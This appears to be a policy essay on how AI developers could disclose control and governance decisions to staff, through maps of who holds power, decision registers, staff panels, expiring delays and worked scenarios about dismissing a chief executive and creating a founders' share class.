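A map with dated versions would also reveal gradual changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that it did so in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Both might be describing the same reorganisation. If OpenAI had published who held the team's powers in June and in August, its staff could have compared the two lists.

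Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can also use a map to see whom to pressure. A company can leave out the names of people in security roles, but it can hardly hide who its chief executive and directors are.

### A register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record each important decision in a register before acting on it. An entry would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full register. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not the people who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely.

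Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They also offer no test of whether a register improves decisions.

For a merger, the company could open a register entry when it signs a confidentiality agreement or hires a bank. Staff would see the entry only after the announcement, but they could then work out from its date how long the company had kept the talks secret. If managers had assured staff in May that no sale was under discussion, and the register showed that the company had hired a bank in April, staff would know not to rely on such assurances.

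Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a developer classify a record's contents but would always require it to disclose that the record exists. That is too strict for an investigation of a chief executive, because the investigation's existence has to stay secret. The developer could instead leave a sealed entry with an independent director and disclose it later.

### Six rules and how they fit together

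The table adds four further rules to the map and the register. The time limits are illustrative, and a developer could choose others.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Exception | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | A listed power changes hands | All staff and the public | The day of the change | Names in security roles | Yearly outside check against the charter and board resolutions |
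| Register | A confidentiality agreement, a hired adviser or a draft resolution | An independent director, then all staff in summary | Before the next step, with the summary after the announcement | Sealed entries | An auditor compares entries with lawyers' and bankers' bills |
| Notice | A final decision, or a request for shareholders' votes | All staff | No later than the public or those shareholders | Private details | The staff panel can send the notice if the company does not |
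| Reasons | Any notice | All staff | With the notice, or within two working days of an unplanned event | Private, legal or technical details | The panel comments on whether the reasons match what it saw |
| Staff panel | A planned control decision or change of chief executive | A small elected group, in confidence | At least ten days before the decision is final | An investigation, until the evidence is safe | The decision waits until the ten days have passed |
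| Expiring delay | Any temporary exception | An independent director | Lapses after 30 days | Renewal in writing, with reasons | The information is released unless someone signs a renewal |

The rules depend on one another. Staff would have nobody but the panel to confirm that a statement of reasons was honest. If the developer didn't have to give reasons, the panel might be fully informed while other staff learned nothing. The register shows the independent director which periods of secrecy will end soon.

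OpenAI allows itself 30 days to explain changes to its framework, which would be far too long for the removal of a chief executive. After its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, almost all of the staff had signed a letter opposing the board by the next working day. A board that chooses when to announce a dismissal can prepare its reasons first. It needs extra time only when an executive dies, resigns without warning or appears in a leaked document.

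A developer's standard confidentiality agreements should let it share information with the panel, as they do with its lawyers and bankers. Otherwise a buyer could insist on terms that prevent the developer from following its own disclosure rules.

The expiring delay puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to keep a secret. A director who wants another month must give a signed reason. After two renewals, the decision could pass to someone outside management, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest an expiry date for the instructions that companies give to AI agents, because an instruction can outlast the purpose that justified it.

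### Making the rules binding

A chief executive who adopts these rules as company policy could drop them the week before a merger. One remedy is a rule that changes take effect only 60 days after staff hear of them. The company also needs someone who can enforce that delay.

An employment contract would give each employee a claim if the company broke its promise to disclose, but a court would struggle to calculate damages for late disclosure and would be unlikely to undo a merger. A charter binds the directors, and shareholders can sue over breaches, but employees without stock probably could not. A founder with a voting majority could elect directors who would help her amend the charter, so amending the disclosure clause should also require another body's consent. OpenAI already owes Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, and a developer could make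 a similar agreement that covers its staff.

A charter can also close the largest gap in the rules, which don't cover a founder selling her own shares because the sale isn't a company decision. Under many charters, shares with extra votes become ordinary shares when they are sold. The hypothetical founder's charter lets the extra votes pass to a buyer, but it could allow this only if the panel had received ten days' notice. She could still sell in secret, but the buyer would then get 10 votes per 100 shares, not a majority. This condition would have to be in place before she wanted to sell.

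### Evaluators and regulators as recipients

A developer could instead inform outsiders, whose careers do not depend on it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

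| Recipient | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff today | What the company tells them or their work reveals | Little beyond their general opinions | Nothing formally, but they can refuse to work or leave together |
| A staff panel under the rules above | Terms and reasons before a decision is final | Its opinion, once the decision is public | Nothing, but it gets ten days to object |
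| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Reports with narrow redactions | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Matters within their agreed scope | Findings, after any redactions or delay | Nothing |
| Delaware's attorney general, for OpenAI | Significant governance changes, in advance | Court filings and public statements | She can ask a court to block a misuse of the nonprofit's assets |
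| The SEC, for listed companies | Required filings, and more if it investigates | Most filings | Misleading sales of stock, but not a sale to a careless owner |

Evaluators are better placed than employees to publish bad news about a model, but they are not an obvious substitute for telling staff about control decisions. If ordinary employees can't see a merger plan, an evaluator with an employee's access probably can't either. The agreed scope of an evaluation can also leave out the board's decisions altogether. And evaluators can't stop work or quit together as staff can, so a board risks less by ignoring them.

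Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's evaluators with bank supervisors and find that the evaluators lack pay that does not depend on the company, fixed steps for escalating a concern, and the power to halt something. They want developers to pay into a common fund, and want an unresolved concern to go to a named manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A staff panel could use the same route. But formal powers may go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

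Regulators can have the power to stop a deal, but only on the grounds their laws give them. American antitrust authorities, for example, receive confidential notice of large mergers and can sue to block those they believe would harm competition. Pistillo and colleagues say that governments mostly see only what companies volunteer about the transfer of research to AI agents, and they want a US government body to set a minimum standard for reporting it. Apollo Research, which published their proposal, is also one of OpenAI's assessors, so it knows the subject well but has a stake in it.

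A developer can disclose to more than one recipient. The panel might notice that a new owner could abolish the safety team's veto, the evaluators could say how much the veto matters for the next model, and an attorney general might have the authority to require the developer to keep it.

### Removing a chief executive for lack of candour

Suppose a private developer has 800 employees, a nine-member staff panel and seven directors, one of whom is the chief executive. Investors cannot replace the directors. Two managers tell the other six directors that the chief executive falsely claimed a model had passed its safety review.

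| Day | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The six other directors open a sealed register entry with a 30-day limit and hire a lawyer | The directors and the lawyer |
| 2–10 | The lawyer copies the records and interviews witnesses | The witnesses, each in confidence |
| 11 | The directors question the chief executive, put her on leave and appoint a deputy who has agreed to defend the decision. The panel receives the evidence without witnesses' names | All staff learn of the leave and that it concerns her candour with the board |
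| 12–20 | The chief executive answers in writing, and the panel reads both sides and questions the directors | The panel |
| 21 | The panel gives its opinion | The directors |
| 22 | The board dismisses her and publishes its reasons, with the panel's comment | Everyone |
| 23 | The company updates the map and publishes a summary of the register entry | Everyone |

The sealed entry protects the evidence for the ten days when secrecy matters most. The panel then gives staff a judgement from colleagues they elected, who have read the accusations and the reply. Staff at OpenAI had no such judgement in 2023. If the evidence turns out to be weak, the board can reinstate the chief executive before it has dismissed her.

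The days between the leave and the dismissal are dangerous for the board. The chief executive could call her allies, and a large investor could offer jobs to everyone who follows her. OpenAI's board gave way in five days, and these rules would leave the dispute open for eleven days. If the panel split five to four, its comment might make matters worse. Staff with shares to sell might also want her back whatever the evidence showed.

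The directors could ignore the rules and dismiss her on the first day. If the charter voided such a dismissal, a possibly dishonest executive would stay in charge while lawyers argued. It would be safer to let the dismissal stand but limit the deputy's appointment to 30 days, so that the directors had to give their reasons before choosing a permanent successor.

### A share class that gives the founders a majority

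Suppose a private developer with 1,500 employees plans to go public in four months. Its three founders hold 12% of the votes, staff hold 20% and outside investors hold 68%. The founders want a special share that would give them 51%.

On day 1 the founders ask the company's lawyers to draft a share that would give them 51% of the votes, and the company opens a register entry. On day 3 the panel receives the draft, checks the map and sees that a board resolution protects the safety team's power to delay releases. With the new share, the founders could elect directors who would repeal that resolution. On day 13 the panel advises the company to accept the share only if it lapses when the founders leave and repealing the resolution requires the consent of an independent trustee. The founders agree to the first condition and refuse the second.

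The board approves the plan on day 20. That morning, before asking any investor to vote, the company sends all staff the terms, the founders' reasons and the panel's opinion. It sends the consent forms to shareholders on day 21 but has promised not to count them until day 31. Employees with voting stock can use those ten days to compare views, and the others can question the founders. By day 32 the founders have enough votes, the share takes effect and the company updates the map.

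Staff could not have blocked this plan, because the founders and investors together held 80% of the votes. They gained a condition on how long the founders' power lasts, and they know which protection they didn't get. They might have gained more if the founders had feared losing researchers just before the listing.

A rule requiring developers to tell staff no later than they tell the public would have let Anthropic wait until it published its filing on 26 October. By then, it had been asking stockholders to approve its founders' share for at least 32 days. The rule therefore also needs to require developers to tell staff no later than stockholders.

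The founders could also try to give the panel less time by having their personal lawyers draft the share's terms and bringing the draft to the company on day 19. The ten-day period prevents this if it starts when the panel receives the draft, because the board then can't approve the plan before day 29.

### Ways round the rules

A company can comply with every rule and still tell its staff very little. It might announce that it has "simplified its capital structure to support long-term goals" when it has given one person control. This would be harder if every statement had to include who gained power, who lost it, which safety protections the new holder could remove, and how many directors voted against the change. The panel could refuse to confirm a statement that omitted any of these.

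The panel may lose its independence. If the chief executive chooses its members or decides their promotions, they have reason to approve of what they read. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss a supervisor and who pays its pension. It would help to elect members for fixed terms and to let only an independent director approve their dismissal. Even an honest panel can gradually adopt management's view over a year of confidential meetings, so choosing a few members by lot each year would bring in people who had not attended them.

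Decision-making can also shift to settings the rules do not cover. Directors might settle a merger privately and open the register entry only the day before they sign, when it is too late to act on any objections. An auditor may spot this from a banker's bill, but a private agreement between two founders would not produce one. Alphabet may make the important decisions at Google DeepMind, so a map that covered only the laboratory's own managers would leave out the people who matter most.

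AI agents create another gap in the map. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to let agents approve expensive training runs and releases. The map might still name a human who formally holds the power but routinely accepts whatever an agent recommends. Listing the agent as well, with the person who answers for it and the date its authority expires, would be more honest.

Published statistics would help staff judge whether a company follows its rules, but a company can inflate those too. Suppose it registers 100 decisions, of which 90 are routine appointments and ten affect control. If it gives the panel advance notice of only the appointments, it can truthfully report that it gave notice of 90% of its decisions. It should therefore report control decisions separately, along with how many it changed after the panel objected and how many times it renewed a delay.
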